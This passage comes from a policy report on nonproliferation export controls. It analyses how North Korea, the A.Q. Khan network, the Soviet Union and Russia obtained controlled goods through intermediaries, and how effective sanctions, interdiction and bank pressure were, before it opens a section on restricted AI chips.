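Their own evidence shows that the rings had not reached that point. North Korean agents reportedly tried to buy British-made aluminium tubes for about 4,000 centrifuges from a German company, and authorities stopped a shipment on its way through Egypt. Khan's network relied on European engineers. Karp cites a later analysis that found North Korea had depended on Russian technology even for missiles it exported. If so, the missile ring drew on an MTCR member.

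Since then North Korea has become much less dependent on foreign suppliers. NTI's *North Korea Missile Overview* describes its missile programme as almost completely indigenous. Spector writes that Iran and North Korea have improved their missiles partly through secret cooperation, which export controls can do little to stop. Braun and Chyba's warning therefore fits these two countries fairly well, but the developing world in general less well, since Libya renounced its nuclear programme in 2003 and few other countries are trying to build long-range missiles.

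### Why North Korea sold fewer missiles

North Korea started its missile export business by copying a few Soviet-made Scuds that it bought from Egypt in the late 1970s. It entered the world market in 1987 and became the leading exporter of ballistic missiles, ahead of Russia and China, according to 38 North's *North Korea’s Shrinking Role in the Global Missile Market* (2011). According to a press report reproduced in North Korean Economy Watch's *On the demand for DPRK-made missiles* (2011), North Korea had supplied 40 percent of developing countries' ballistic missile imports since 1987.

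Both claims come from Joshua Pollack, who had to reconstruct the deliveries from American reports on arms transfers. Those reports contain little about North Korea specifically (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), so the exact percentages are less certain than the trend. More than 80 percent of the deliveries of complete missiles took place before 1994. Yet in 2003 the Bush administration was still calling North Korea "the world's number one merchant for ballistic missiles", as quoted in *Domestic Politics and Stakeholders in the North Korean Missile Development Program* (Pinkston, 2003).

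That year the United States also launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to intercept suspicious shipments. Pollack, in *Ballistic Trajectory*, points out that the initiative came a decade too late to explain the fall in deliveries. His explanation is that demand fell, partly because North Korea had sold missile production equipment to many of its customers, especially in the Middle East. By the late 1990s North Korea mainly supplied parts and materials, according to the longer version of Pollack's abstract on the Rising Powers Initiative website.

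A customer with its own production line needs fewer complete missiles. In the pricing example, selling the buyer a plant lowers the $10 million cost of making the component at home, which lowers the most that any outsider can charge. By selling plants, North Korea thus undermined its own market. The fall in deliveries is only partly good news, because some of the lost sales were of missiles that former customers could now build themselves. This effect of plant sales also supports the MTCR members' decision to treat production plants more strictly than missiles.

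### What changed outsiders' conduct

To curb outside suppliers, governments have admitted them to the regimes, asked them to follow the rules without joining, imposed sanctions, and offered technology in return for restraint. China's conduct changed most clearly when the United States combined an offer with a threat.

The best example is nuclear trade. The United States and China concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but Congress would not let it take effect until the president certified that China's conduct met certain conditions. Before a summit in October 1997, China published nuclear export regulations, joined the Zangger Committee and promised to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. President Clinton then agreed to implement the 1985 agreement, which allowed American companies to sell China reactors. American intelligence agencies later became less confident that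 China was keeping its promise on Iran. Even so, China significantly reduced its nuclear and missile transfers during the 1990s, according to American government reports.

To curb China's missile exports, Washington offered it business launching American satellites. It had allowed such launches since 1988, and in return for the 2000 pledge it agreed to resume processing export licences for the satellites. In September 2001, after the reported shipments to Pakistan, it imposed sanctions that blocked those licences again. China published its missile control list eleven months later. The sequence suggests that the prospect of renewed satellite trade helped, but an approaching summit also gave China a reason to act. Kan observes that Beijing treated non-proliferation more as part of its relationship with Washington than as a commitment to international standards. Restraint obtained this way may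 not last if that relationship worsens.

Sanctions alone had uneven results. About half of the Chinese organisations that the United States sanctioned were penalised more than once, which suggests the first penalty often failed. But by 2006 some sanctioned state-owned arms companies were asking for American training in export controls, which Kan takes as evidence that sanctions had hurt their business. A large company with foreign customers has more to lose from sanctions than a dealer like Li, who used a series of front companies.

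A regime can use admission to influence a country mainly before that country joins. China signed its second reactor contract with Pakistan just before the NSG decided whether to admit China, and it supplied more reactors after becoming a member. Brazil and South Korea, by contrast, negotiated over their rocket programmes before they joined the MTCR.

Unilateral adherence has been tested less. Since 2014 the MTCR has formally recognised states that promise to control everything on its list, including later additions. Such a promise would have removed the ambiguity in China's early pledges, but the states that have completed the process were not major missile exporters. Israel has instead promised the United States that it will follow the MTCR guidelines, which exempts it from potential American missile sanctions. It therefore made the promise partly because of the threat of sanctions, and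 it has remained a large exporter of drones.

Offering technology as an incentive also has drawbacks. Critics objected that satellite launches subsidised China's missile industry, since the company that launched the satellites had been under missile sanctions. Congress later prohibited all satellite transfers to China. This stopped the subsidy, but Washington could no longer offer launches in exchange for better control of missile exports.

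## How do intermediaries carry controlled goods to barred buyers?

When only regime members make an item of the quality a weapons programme needs, as with the Swiss pressure gauges ordered for Iran, a barred buyer has to get it through an intermediary. This may be a broker, reseller, front company or shipper, whose job is to make the forbidden sale look permitted.

### Five routes and the checks they defeat

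Before a controlled item leaves a country, officials may check who is buying it, where it is going, what it is for, whether the control list covers it, and what is physically crossing the border. Each route in the table defeats one of these checks. The cases come from *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005), *The A.Q. Khan Illicit Nuclear Trade Network and Implications for Nonproliferation Efforts* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2006), and *Restricting North Korea's Access to Finance* (Park, 2017), a Harvard researcher's congressional testimony.

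| Route | Check it defeats | Published case |
|---|---|---|
| Front company | Who is buying | A Hong Kong company obtained Japanese medical equipment for a North Korean trader, filling in the forms with its own registrations and licences |
| Transshipment | Where the item is going | A Spanish machine tool reached Libya by way of South Africa and Dubai |
| False end-use statement | What the item is for | Members of A. Q. Khan's network gave manufacturers cover stories for the parts they ordered |
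| Purchase below the threshold | Whether the list covers the item | North Korea sought aluminium tubing in Germany that fell below the listed strength |
| Training and designs | What crosses the border | Khan's network trained Libyans and supplied manufacturing instructions |

Deals often combine several routes. The trader Asher Karni allegedly asked a French firm for electrical switches that Pakistan wanted and that can be used in nuclear weapons. The firm told him he would need an export licence for Pakistan. He then went to an American company and named South Africa as the destination, which required no licence because South Africa belonged to the NSG. In 2003 the South African authorities let the switches go on to Pakistan, apparently unaware that American investigators, acting on a tip-off, had already had the switches disabled.

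Transshipment also appears in the later trade in electronics for Russia and in AI chips. Training and designs are the hardest of the five to stop at a border. The NSG's rules cover technology as well as goods, and would have covered the plans Khan took from the Netherlands. But a customs officer can't inspect what an engineer remembers or sends over the internet. Blackford concludes that governments have to rely on the threat of prosecution.

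### From buying for Pakistan to selling to Libya

Khan's network first supplied Pakistan's own enrichment programme. Pakistani scientists and military officers posed as diplomats at the country's missions abroad and helped him buy equipment from hundreds of companies in twenty or more countries, according to The Nation's *Pakistan’s Bomb*. Over time Khan and his associates started selling as well. Albright and Hinderstein date his first major sale to 1987, when Iran received centrifuge designs and sample machines. In the mid-1990s he sent Iran surplus centrifuges of a type Pakistan had replaced with a better one.

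Khan also seems to have approached Iraq. In October 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, a man claiming to represent Khan offered Iraqi intelligence a weapon design and help with enrichment. The man said Khan would obtain whatever else Iraq needed from Western Europe through a company in Dubai. Iraq's nuclear officials suspected a trap and asked for a sample, which they later said never came. UN inspectors found the Iraqi memo about the offer in 1995, eight years before any government moved to shut the network down. Khan and the Pakistani government denied that he had made the offer.

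Libya was the most ambitious customer. Starting in 1997, it bought some of Pakistan's older machines, then ordered 10,000 of the newer type. Each has roughly 100 different components, so the order required about a million parts. The network decided to have them made outside Pakistan, which is why it needed workshops in so many countries.

A Malaysian company, Scomi Precision Engineering, contracted to make about 15 percent of the components. A South African company allegedly made piping and related equipment, and other parts came from Turkey. Most of the machinery for a factory where Libya could make its own parts came from Europe, particularly from or through Spain and Italy. Some of this machinery wasn't on the NSG's dual-use list but was good enough for the job because the network also supplied detailed instructions. Most of what inspectors later found in Libya had travelled through Dubai,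 some of it more than once.

Accounts differ on how much the participants knew. The journalist Steve Coll interviewed people who had supplied technology to the network, and the Carnegie Endowment's summary of those interviews describes most of the central figures as well-to-do and motivated by greed. Albright and Hinderstein say that many suppliers did not know what their parts were for. Both may be right, since a broker who arranges a whole plant knows more than a workshop that makes one component. The Malaysian police report, the first detailed public account of the network, calls for more caution because it drew largely on interviews with B.S.A. Tahir, Khan's business partner. Blackford also notes that it stressed the role of companies in other countries to deflect criticism of Malaysia.

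American intelligence had watched Khan since the late 1970s, but Washington had other priorities in its relations with Pakistan, and Pakistan denied the accusations. By 2003 the CIA had penetrated the Malaysian factory. Satellites followed a shipment from there to Dubai, where someone relabelled it "used machinery" and moved it to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, according to the news digest OODA Loop. In October 2003 American, British, German and Italian authorities had the ship diverted to Italy and seized the parts. Libya gave up its programme that December. It had received many components, but not enough to assemble complete centrifuges of the newer type.

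Khan confessed in February 2004 to selling nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. Pakistan pardoned him conditionally and put him under house arrest. It detained many others but, when Albright and Hinderstein wrote, it had prosecuted none of them and had not let foreign investigators interview Khan. Other countries treated his alleged helpers more harshly. By August 2005 police in several countries had arrested most of the known organisers, and many faced charges. Malaysia held Tahir as a security threat without charging him. South Africa had arrested three people and was prosecuting two, a German and a Swiss citizen. Because those cases were still open, the arrests showed that brokers risked prosecution but not how severely they would be punished.

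### Missing laws and unused ones

Malaysia had no law that covered the parts. Its police said the company had done nothing illegal because the Atomic Energy Licensing Act did not control them. The police added that Malaysia was outside the NSG and that the NPT did not list centrifuge components. Blackford finds the last argument legally plausible but thinks most governments would still have considered the export improper.

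Pakistan was outside both the NPT and the regimes and had made no explicit international promise to control its exports. The United Arab Emirates, which includes Dubai, had little clear obligation to examine goods that were only passing through.

South Africa, by contrast, belonged to the NSG, had a non-proliferation law, and had accepted the stricter inspection protocol, which obliged it to report exports of centrifuge parts to the IAEA. Yet it had allowed the Spanish machine tool, which was on the NSG's list, to go to Dubai. It apparently did not know that a factory on its territory was making centrifuge parts until investigators elsewhere told it. In September 2004 it seized eleven shipping containers of the parts. Turkey was also an NSG member, and its companies had made parts for the network.

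NSG members relaxed their checks on exports to one another, which helped smugglers. Companies working for Khan in South Africa and Turkey could receive goods from other members with almost no questions about their use. Karni's order exploited the same relaxed checks. A buyer who finds one careless member can therefore get goods from all the others. In June 2005 the NSG agreed that suppliers should consider whether the receiving state has effective export controls.

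The South African case also suggests that a government can catch such work before the parts reach a port if it enforces a ban on possessing them without a licence. Prosecutors charged the two men under the non-proliferation law for the machine tool, but used the Nuclear Energy Act, which contains such a ban, for the centrifuge parts.

### North Korea's paid middlemen

North Korea buys through state trading companies, some of whose managers pose as diplomats. John Park and Massachusetts Institute of Technology researcher Jim Walsh spent three years interviewing defectors who had worked for these companies. Their 2016 study examined the purchasing as a business, looking at how the managers found and paid partners, and how they insured and moved the cargo.

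*Stopping North Korea, Inc* (2016), the Brookings Institution's record of an event, reports that sanctions had made North Korea better at buying. As the risk of dealing with its companies rose, Chinese middlemen demanded higher fees, which attracted more capable middlemen. These firms could arrange finance and shipping, and some used part of the fee to bribe local officials. Park explained at the event that the buyer often paid most of the price only at the end, so investigators had less early movement of money to notice.

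The managers had also stopped making short trips to buy particular items and had moved with their families to Chinese commercial centres, where they learned the local market and became better at choosing partners. Much of their purchasing went unnoticed among the huge volume of ordinary Chinese trade.

The interviews are good evidence of how the trade worked, because few other people could have described it, but weaker evidence that sanctions caused the improvement. Park traces much of the change to agreements that China and North Korea announced in October 2009, which signalled to Chinese companies that they could legally do business with North Koreans. Trade between the two countries then grew sharply, and coal exports gave North Korea large funds inside China. North Korea's buyers might have found better middlemen in these years even without new sanctions.

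The rise in fees is easier to attribute to sanctions, since the middlemen charged more for the added risk. Sanctions therefore succeeded in raising costs but failed on another measure. Walsh pointed out that North Korea's missile and nuclear tests had increased as sanctions tightened, but this doesn't show what the programme would have achieved with cheaper parts.

More recent sanctions cases suggest that North Korea still buys this way. In December 2024 the United States sanctioned two North Koreans who had been involved in buying for the missile programme since at least 2018 and ran a business in China. In testimony to a US congressional commission, Ruggiero (2025) objects that the United States did not sanction the Chinese banks, companies or individuals that had probably helped them. If Park and Walsh are right, penalties that miss the middlemen mostly raise the fees those middlemen charge.

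### Can a network be broken at its centre?

Montgomery is more hopeful in *Ringing in Proliferation*. He argues that nuclear and missile networks were shaped like a wheel, with a hub such as Pakistan and customers at the ends of the spokes. He thinks pressuring the hub was the best way to break the network, because the customers lacked the practical knowledge to replace what it gave them.

The shape of a network affects how much one arrest disrupts it. Suppose ten customers and suppliers deal with each other only through one organiser. They form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, all of which depend on the organiser. If the police arrest one of the ten, 36 pairs can still work together, but if they arrest the organiser, none can. If the ten also trade directly, as Braun and Chyba feared that North Korea, Pakistan and others were learning to do, arresting any one member, including the organiser, leaves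 the direct links among the others in place.

The end of Khan's network supports Montgomery in part. After Khan's arrest and Libya's cooperation, many of his suppliers went out of business or were arrested. But the designs were easy to copy, and Iran and North Korea kept what they had learned. Albright and Hinderstein worried that copies could become the core of another network. Pressure on the hub also came late. Pakistan's government feared that moving against Khan would disrupt its own weapons programme. According to Colin Powell, then US secretary of state, Pakistan detained him only after the United States warned that it was about to publish what it knew.

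The Chinese middlemen Park and Walsh describe buy industrial equipment, a job that many firms could do, and a large enough fee will bring in a replacement. Khan, by contrast, sold knowledge that few others could offer. Montgomery's advice therefore fits suppliers of scarce technology better than it fits brokers of ordinary goods.

North Korea's side of the trade may still be vulnerable. Park cited findings by C4ADS, a Washington research group, and the Asan Institute in Seoul that only a small number of North Koreans were behind the country's overseas networks. Managers who have spent years learning the Chinese market would be harder to replace than the firms they hire. Park proposed using China's own anti-corruption campaign to break up the partnerships between these managers and firms, and cited as a precedent a September 2016 case against a trading company in the border city of Dandong.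 He acknowledged that this depended on China's leaders.

### What has stopped shipments

Catch-all controls have at least one clear success. In 2003 Germany used one to refuse the aluminium tubing for North Korea, although it was below the NSG's threshold, because officials concluded that it was meant for centrifuges. The tubes that authorities stopped on their way through Egypt were probably from the same order. If so, German officials recognised the danger, but their refusal did not keep the tubes from leaving Germany. Blackford doubts that every NSG member has the intelligence or the political will to use such controls well.

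Resolution 1540 addressed the gap that Malaysia's police had described. It bound states outside the regimes, including Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, and covered transshipment as well as exports. Its practical effect is harder to establish, because it provides no way to verify that a state's controls are adequate until something has gone wrong. South Africa's case also suggests that legal duties have limited effect, since the country already had binding obligations to report such exports. Blackford cites a study of 20 states which found that economic and political interests, more than fear of proliferation, determined how seriously they carried out export controls. Technical help and access to trade may therefore do more to improve controls than the resolution's implied threat of sanctions.

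The most dramatic success of interdiction, the interception of cargo on its way to the buyer, was the seizure on the ship BBC China. Many people credit it with persuading Libya to reveal much more of its programme, though American officials have contradicted each other on whether it was an operation of the Proliferation Security Initiative. The case also shows how much interdiction depends on intelligence. The authorities knew about the Malaysian parts because the CIA had access to the factory, and without that advance information they might have missed the whole cargo. They left many centrifuge parts made in Turkey on board because they did not know the ship was carrying them.

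Companies could provide some of that information, because they often see a suspicious order before any government does. In Karni's case, the French firm told him that he needed a licence, but no system existed for reporting such an inquiry to other countries, so he could start again with an American supplier. A tip-off exposed the deal, but the public account does not identify who gave it, so it can't be counted as a success for company reporting.

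Companies also need a reason to check their orders. Many of Khan's suppliers had little motive to question cover stories, and some worked in countries where officials were unlikely to question them either. Germany makes designated company officials legally responsible for improper exports, so they have a personal interest in checking orders. But even a careful workshop may find nothing suspicious to report when it receives a drawing of a single part.

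## How far can a coalition restrict ordinary commercial goods?

A workshop that makes centrifuge parts has few customers and can look closely at each order. A company that sells computer chips, milling machines or industrial chemicals may have thousands of customers, nearly all of them honest. Much of its output goes through distributors, who resell it to people the manufacturer never meets. A barred buyer can try one seller after another until somebody agrees, and can hide a box of chips much more easily than a reactor vessel.

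The amounts involved are also so small that they hardly show in the sellers' total sales. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, KSE Institute, Kyiv, 2026) found that even before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russia took an almost negligible share of Western exports of the electronics and tools most useful for its weapons.

Having many lawful buyers also makes screening harder. Suppose that 10 of a distributor's 10,000 customers are buying for a weapons programme, and that a check flags 95 percent of them and 2 percent of the lawful buyers. The check would flag about 209 customers, fewer than 10 of whom are buying for the programme. The distributor must then investigate them all or turn away about 200 lawful buyers.

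### CoCom and the Soviet lag

CoCom, the Cold War committee that Wassenaar replaced, had 17 members when it closed in March 1994, according to Wikipedia's *Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls*. Its embargo always had exceptions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 American government study, tabulates those that members approved, including some for computers.

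The Soviet Union nevertheless fell behind in computing. Asia Times cites unsourced estimates that the country was at least seven years behind in electronics by the mid-1980s. The figure is doubtful, but the main dispute is over how much of the lag CoCom caused.

Good evidence suggests that the Soviet economy would have lagged even without the restrictions. A 1969 CIA assessment, quoted in AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today*, concluded that the Soviet system delayed the use of foreign technology even after the country had imported or copied it. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, which draws on Soviet archives, similarly reports that Soviet organisations competed with each other for the restricted computers that got through, and that the country used them badly.

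Much restricted technology still reached the Soviet Union. A panel of the US National Academies reported that between 1976 and 1980 Soviet collectors met more than 3,500 requests from industrial ministries for foreign hardware and documents. The Soviets themselves estimated that about 70 percent of what they acquired in the West was under export control. This shows that they got around CoCom's controls, but also that Soviet ministries could not simply buy what they wanted. The count includes only requests that were met, so it does not show how many failed.

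The evidence that controls mattered is less direct. AFSA points to how hard Moscow lobbied against them. Soviet leaders evidently thought the controls were harmful, though they may have overestimated the harm. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010), a history thesis on the 1960s, argues that changes in Western controls produced corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy. This is evidence that the controls influenced Soviet policy, but it doesn't show that they set Soviet technology back by years.

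Asia Times offers a comparison with China, which faced much milder restrictions and built a large electronics industry with the help of Western computers. But China was also opening its economy, so it removed some internal obstacles at about the same time as the West relaxed the external ones.

CoCom therefore probably lengthened a lag that had mostly domestic causes. Its effect on weapons may have differed from its effect on the wider economy. The Heritage Foundation, which favoured strict controls, argued that the Soviet military put new technology into weapons faster than Western forces did. If so, the CIA's point about slow adoption applies mainly to civilian factories, and a few leaked machines could do real military harm.

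The best-known breach concerned such machines. In 1980 the Soviet Union wanted Japanese equipment to cut quiet submarine propellers. No CoCom member could legally sell it that equipment. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1987 that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of Japan's Toshiba, had colluded with the Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg to win the $17 million contract. The buyer was Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with links to the KGB, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg case*. Lawyers whom Toshiba hired to investigate concluded that the subsidiary's top managers had knowingly authorised the sale.

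The American government maintained that the eight machines had made Soviet submarines much harder to detect. According to Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the company replied that the Soviet Union already had French equipment. Toshiba had an obvious reason to say so, but Norwegian police found some support for the claim. Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway* reports that the police learned French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years, and that many had gone to military plants.

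The Toshiba sale was therefore probably less decisive than Washington claimed. CoCom's enforcement was also worse than that one scandal suggested. In a September 1987 statement, President Reagan blamed shortcomings in national control systems (Reagan Library, 1987). The sellers were established manufacturers in member states, so the weakness was inside the coalition.

Critics thought CoCom covered far too much. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* criticised the United States for requiring licences for about 40 percent of its industrial exports, even though American companies no longer had a monopoly on powerful computers or computer-controlled machine tools. Even the Heritage Foundation accepted that controlling an item serves no purpose when truly comparable goods are freely available elsewhere. The two sides disagreed mostly about how often such goods were available.

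### Chemicals and the Australia Group

Before the Australia Group existed, Iraq could buy some of its chemical precursors legally on the commercial market, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). A buyer must now deceive a licensing office, find a supplier outside the group or make the chemical from less restricted ones, each of which presumably takes time and money.

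Public estimates of what weapons programmes paid for precursors, or of how often they found substitute suppliers, are hard to find. Australia's foreign ministry, DFAT, which runs the Australia Group's secretariat, says the control lists have significantly restricted opportunities to obtain materials for chemical and biological weapons. It cites the group's growth from 15 participants to 38 countries and the European Commission as evidence of success. More members mean fewer uncontrolled suppliers, but membership doesn't measure what buyers can still get.

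The few cases on record are mixed. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann, 2025) recounts how a network of Western suppliers helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant at Rabta. The network was exposed in the late 1980s, after the group had begun work, and governments responded by tightening their controls considerably. The affair is therefore evidence against the early controls, but weak evidence about the later ones. The United States also failed to report 27 refusals to the group, which may have left some buyers free to try another member.

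Brockmann also notes that the chemical industry has spread to more countries, which probably makes substitutes easier to find. The Chemical Weapons Convention has made chemical weapons illegal for nearly all states, and this may have reduced demand for precursors regardless of what the Australia Group did. The case for the group therefore rests mainly on reasoning about what buyers have to do after a supplier refuses them.

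### Electronics for Russia since 2022

The trade in electronics for Russia is far better documented. After the invasion of Ukraine, a coalition including the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan restricted exports of many goods. It gave priority to 50 types that Russia needs for weapons, from chips to machine tools. The coalition started from a strong position because its members were Russia's main technology suppliers, as CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* points out. It also had an advantage with chips that CoCom lacked with milling machines, which go on cutting parts for years. Russia has to keep buying chips because each missile destroys the ones inside it when it explodes.

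Russia's imports of the 50 priority types at first fell to well under half of their pre-war average, but Chinese supplies recovered in late 2022. China's share rose from 25–30 percent before the war to 75–85 percent, according to the second edition of the KSE study, *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026).

Estimates of the overall recovery differ widely. The KSE Institute (2024) put imports of priority battlefield goods at $8.77 billion in the first ten months of 2023, only 10 percent below the level before sanctions. A working paper from Bruegel (2024), a Brussels research institute, also described these imports as close to pre-invasion levels. But according to the KSE Institute's 2026 trackers, imports fell by more than half for an extended period and never fully recovered.

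Much of the disagreement probably comes from the data. Russia stopped publishing detailed trade figures in 2022, and the transaction records that researchers obtained unofficially are incomplete after 2023, so the 2026 trackers use what other countries report exporting to Russia. Risinger and colleagues acknowledge that this undercounts the trade. The United Arab Emirates, for example, publishes no product-level figures, and China and Hong Kong seem to report less than Russian customs recorded. The reported fall of "more than half" is therefore likely to be an overstatement.

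The 10 percent figure probably understates the fall in quantity, because it measures spending. If prices rose by 25 percent while spending fell by 10 percent, the quantity bought would be 0.90 / 1.25 = 0.72 of its old level, a fall of 28 percent.

*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) used Russian customs records to compare banned and unbanned imports before and after the invasion. Imports of a product from a country that had banned its export fell by 55 percent relative to other imports, and by nearly 72 percent at the end of 2023. Imports of the same products from friendlier countries such as China and Turkey rose by nearly 150 percent. Imports of sanctioned products from all sources were down 27 percent through 2023, so the new routes had made up for about half the loss.

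Chupilkin, Javorcik and colleagues (2024), in *Decision to leave*, divide the recovery differently, by who owned the trademark on Russia's imports. For industrial and dual-use goods, Western brands sold through traders in neutral countries offset about a fifth of the lost direct trade, and switching to other brands offset a further 23 to 40 percent. Together they offset 43 to 60 percent, close to what Egorov and colleagues found. But Egorov and colleagues conclude that nearly all the increase in imports from friendly countries was rerouting, and that about two-thirds of it was goods made in the countries that had banned them.

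Western companies could in principle stop more of the rerouted goods by checking their distributors, but they can do nothing about a Chinese product that replaces theirs. The two studies cover different goods and define a Western product differently, and neither shows for every item whether Western goods were rerouted or Chinese products replaced them. For processors and similar chips, Risinger and Hilgenstock find that Hong Kong replaced the coalition as a supplier while mainland China did not. They suspect that many of these chips are Western ones that traders sent through Hong Kong.

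Russian companies that had relied on imports that were later banned lost 14 percent of their revenue relative to similar companies, and those in science and technology lost about 20 percent, according to Egorov and colleagues. Firms that had done military procurement work declined too. However, Bruegel's *Use the financial system to enforce export controls on Russia* reports that more than 90 percent of the foreign components found in Russian weapons came from Western producers. This proves that some components get through, but it doesn't show how many weapons Russia was unable to build.

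### How economists infer diversion

Customs records rarely show a diverted shipment directly, so economists look for suspicious changes in trade when sanctions begin. They need a comparison to rule out other causes.

*Lost in transit and other ways of working around trade sanctions* (Chupilkin, Javorcik and Plekhanov, 2024) finds that British and EU exports of sanctioned goods to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan rose by an extra 20 to 45 percent, and that the new routes appeared within two to four months. The extra is the growth in sanctioned goods relative to other goods, over and above any such difference in the rest of the world. For example, if European exports of sanctioned goods to Kazakhstan double while exports of other goods there rise by half, sanctioned goods have grown by a third relative to the rest (2 / 1.5 = 1.33). If sanctioned goods grew no faster than other goods in the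 rest of the world, the extra third is probably connected with Russia.

The study also compared what exporters reported sending with what the destinations reported receiving. From 2017 to 2021, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan recorded receiving 89 to 110 percent of the vehicle parts in one customs category that Britain and the EU reported sending them. In 2022 they recorded 30 percent. Goods travelling overland to these countries can cross Russia, and many apparently stayed there. About half of the abnormal exports to the three countries were missing from the destinations' import records. The economists checked the method on European trade with India, which doesn't share a land border with Russia's customs union, and found no similar gap.

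Brookings' *Transshipments from the EU to Russia* calls this kind of trade massive, and it was massive relative to the transit countries' economies. In 2022 the extra trade was worth 8 to 11 percent of annual output in Kyrgyzstan and Armenia. But it replaced less than 10 percent of the sanctioned goods that Britain and the EU had stopped sending to Russia directly. The share varied widely by product. For more than 450 product categories, the extra exports to the three countries equalled over half of the direct trade lost, and for portable computers they exceeded it.

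The inference can fail in several ways. Some of the increase may be local demand, for example from Kazakh shops that used to buy through Russian distributors and now order from Europe. Brookings thinks the boom is far too large for local demand to explain but admits that its evidence is circumstantial. Chupilkin and colleagues also count a whole customs category as sanctioned even when the ban covers only part of it. The estimate could also be too low. Many Western companies left Russia voluntarily, so traders may have rerouted those companies' unsanctioned goods too, which would put diverted goods in the comparison group.

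The method works worst for the largest trading centres. A few million dollars' worth of extra chips is noticeable in Kyrgyzstan's imports but not in Hong Kong's. Risinger and colleagues consider it unrealistic to separate re-exports to Russia from legitimate trade through Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, tries to narrow the problem by checking whether countries that import a product from the EU also export it to Russia. A match makes diversion more likely, but the two shipments might still contain different goods.

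The measured fall in imports also depends on the baseline. The KSE tracker shows Russian imports of the most sensitive chips from the Netherlands jumping from about $20 million a month in 2021 to $63 million that December, although Chupilkin and colleagues argue that sanctions came too suddenly for Russia to stockpile. A study that used the last months before the invasion as its baseline would exaggerate the later fall in chip imports.

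### What Russia pays

The KSE tracker measures the price premium as

premium = (price Russia pays / price other buyers pay) − 1

Risinger and Hilgenstock found that Russia paid China a premium of about 300 percent for priority goods in 2025, or about four times what China's other customers paid. The premium over world prices, counting all suppliers, stayed below 50 percent for most of the war and seems to have declined recently. Computer-controlled machine tools are the only group whose imports have grown since the controls began. Russia has few alternatives to Chinese suppliers for these tools and pays them a premium of nearly 300 percent.

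Most of these figures should not count as the cost of sanctions. Russia already paid China a premium in 2021, and Risinger and Hilgenstock make no causal claim. The calculation also can't separate higher prices from purchases of better products. Suppose nine out of ten machines that China sells elsewhere cost $10,000 and the tenth costs $100,000, for an average of $19,000. If Russia has lost its German suppliers and now buys equal numbers of each, it pays an average of $55,000. The measured premium is 189 percent, even though Russia pays the same price as other buyers for each machine.

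Studies that measure how prices changed after sanctions find smaller effects. Chupilkin and colleagues estimate that China's prices for dual-use and industrial goods rose by an extra 10 to 15 percent. In the trademark study, Western-branded goods became about 25 percent more expensive relative to other brands. Both studies stop in 2023, when the KSE premium on Chinese goods doubled, so the cost may have risen since. Even so, the premium caused by sanctions is probably much closer to these estimates than to 300 percent. A government at war can usually afford such a premium on a chip that is a small part of a missile's cost.

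### Pressure on banks and transit states

Intermediaries need banks to get paid, and banks have more to lose than a new trading company. The first sign that banks mattered came before governments threatened them directly. Chupilkin and colleagues found that diversion through the three transit countries was considerably weaker for goods that traders usually finance with letters of credit, which are payment guarantees that banks can issue only after checking the customer.

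In December 2023 the United States threatened sanctions against foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's military industry. Cleary Gottlieb's *Impact of Recent US Secondary Sanctions Authority Targeting Foreign Financial Institutions* says that banks in Turkey, China, the United Arab Emirates and Central Asia reportedly began delaying or refusing payments. A senior Treasury official told Reuters that financial flows had declined, though he was judging his own department's policy. Independent trade figures are consistent with his claim. In early 2024 Russia's imports from Turkey were down 33.8 percent and its imports from Kazakhstan were down 24.5 percent, according to the news site The Bell, as cited by the blog jpkoning (2024).

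In 2023, India sold Russia between $1 million and $10 million a month of one group of priority electronics. Sales reached $137 million in August 2024 and fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues link the drop to a warning that the US Treasury allegedly sent to Indian banks in July. Sales peaked a month after the warning, possibly because orders were already under way. India and Russia were also trying to balance their growing trade.

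Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise in the Chinese premium after the American order, although middlemen who face more risk should charge more, as North Korea's did. This may be because nervous banks blocked some payments altogether, which would reduce the number of sales without raising the price of those that went ahead.

Rules for transit have also had a partial effect. In February 2023 the EU banned the shipment of dual-use goods through Russia to third countries. Afterwards, less of this trade went missing than the trend for other goods would have suggested, but some still did. bne IntelliNews' *New report documents how Central Asian states abet Russian sanctions busting* reports that shipments of some priority goods from Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan to Russia rose again in 2025. Goods going from Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan to Russia face no customs inspections, so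 the two governments would have to create new checks to stop a trade that earns their economies a lot of money.

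## How do restricted AI chips and rented computing power reach barred users?

A Chinese AI developer can have restricted chips smuggled into China, or rent time on the same chips in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. Renting is enough because training a model requires only the results of the chips' calculations, whereas smugglers have to deliver every chip that Russia's factories build into a missile. Smuggling has led to several prosecutions. Renting abroad appeared to be lawful until November 2026, and customs officers could not have stopped it because only data crosses the border.

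### What American rules bar

American law, not a supplier regime, controls these chips, which are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced computing chips and computers containing them, according to its *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). China was the main target. A year later officials tightened the thresholds to catch chips designed to fall just below them. They also extended the controls to Middle Eastern countries and to companies abroad with Chinese headquarters, according to Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*.

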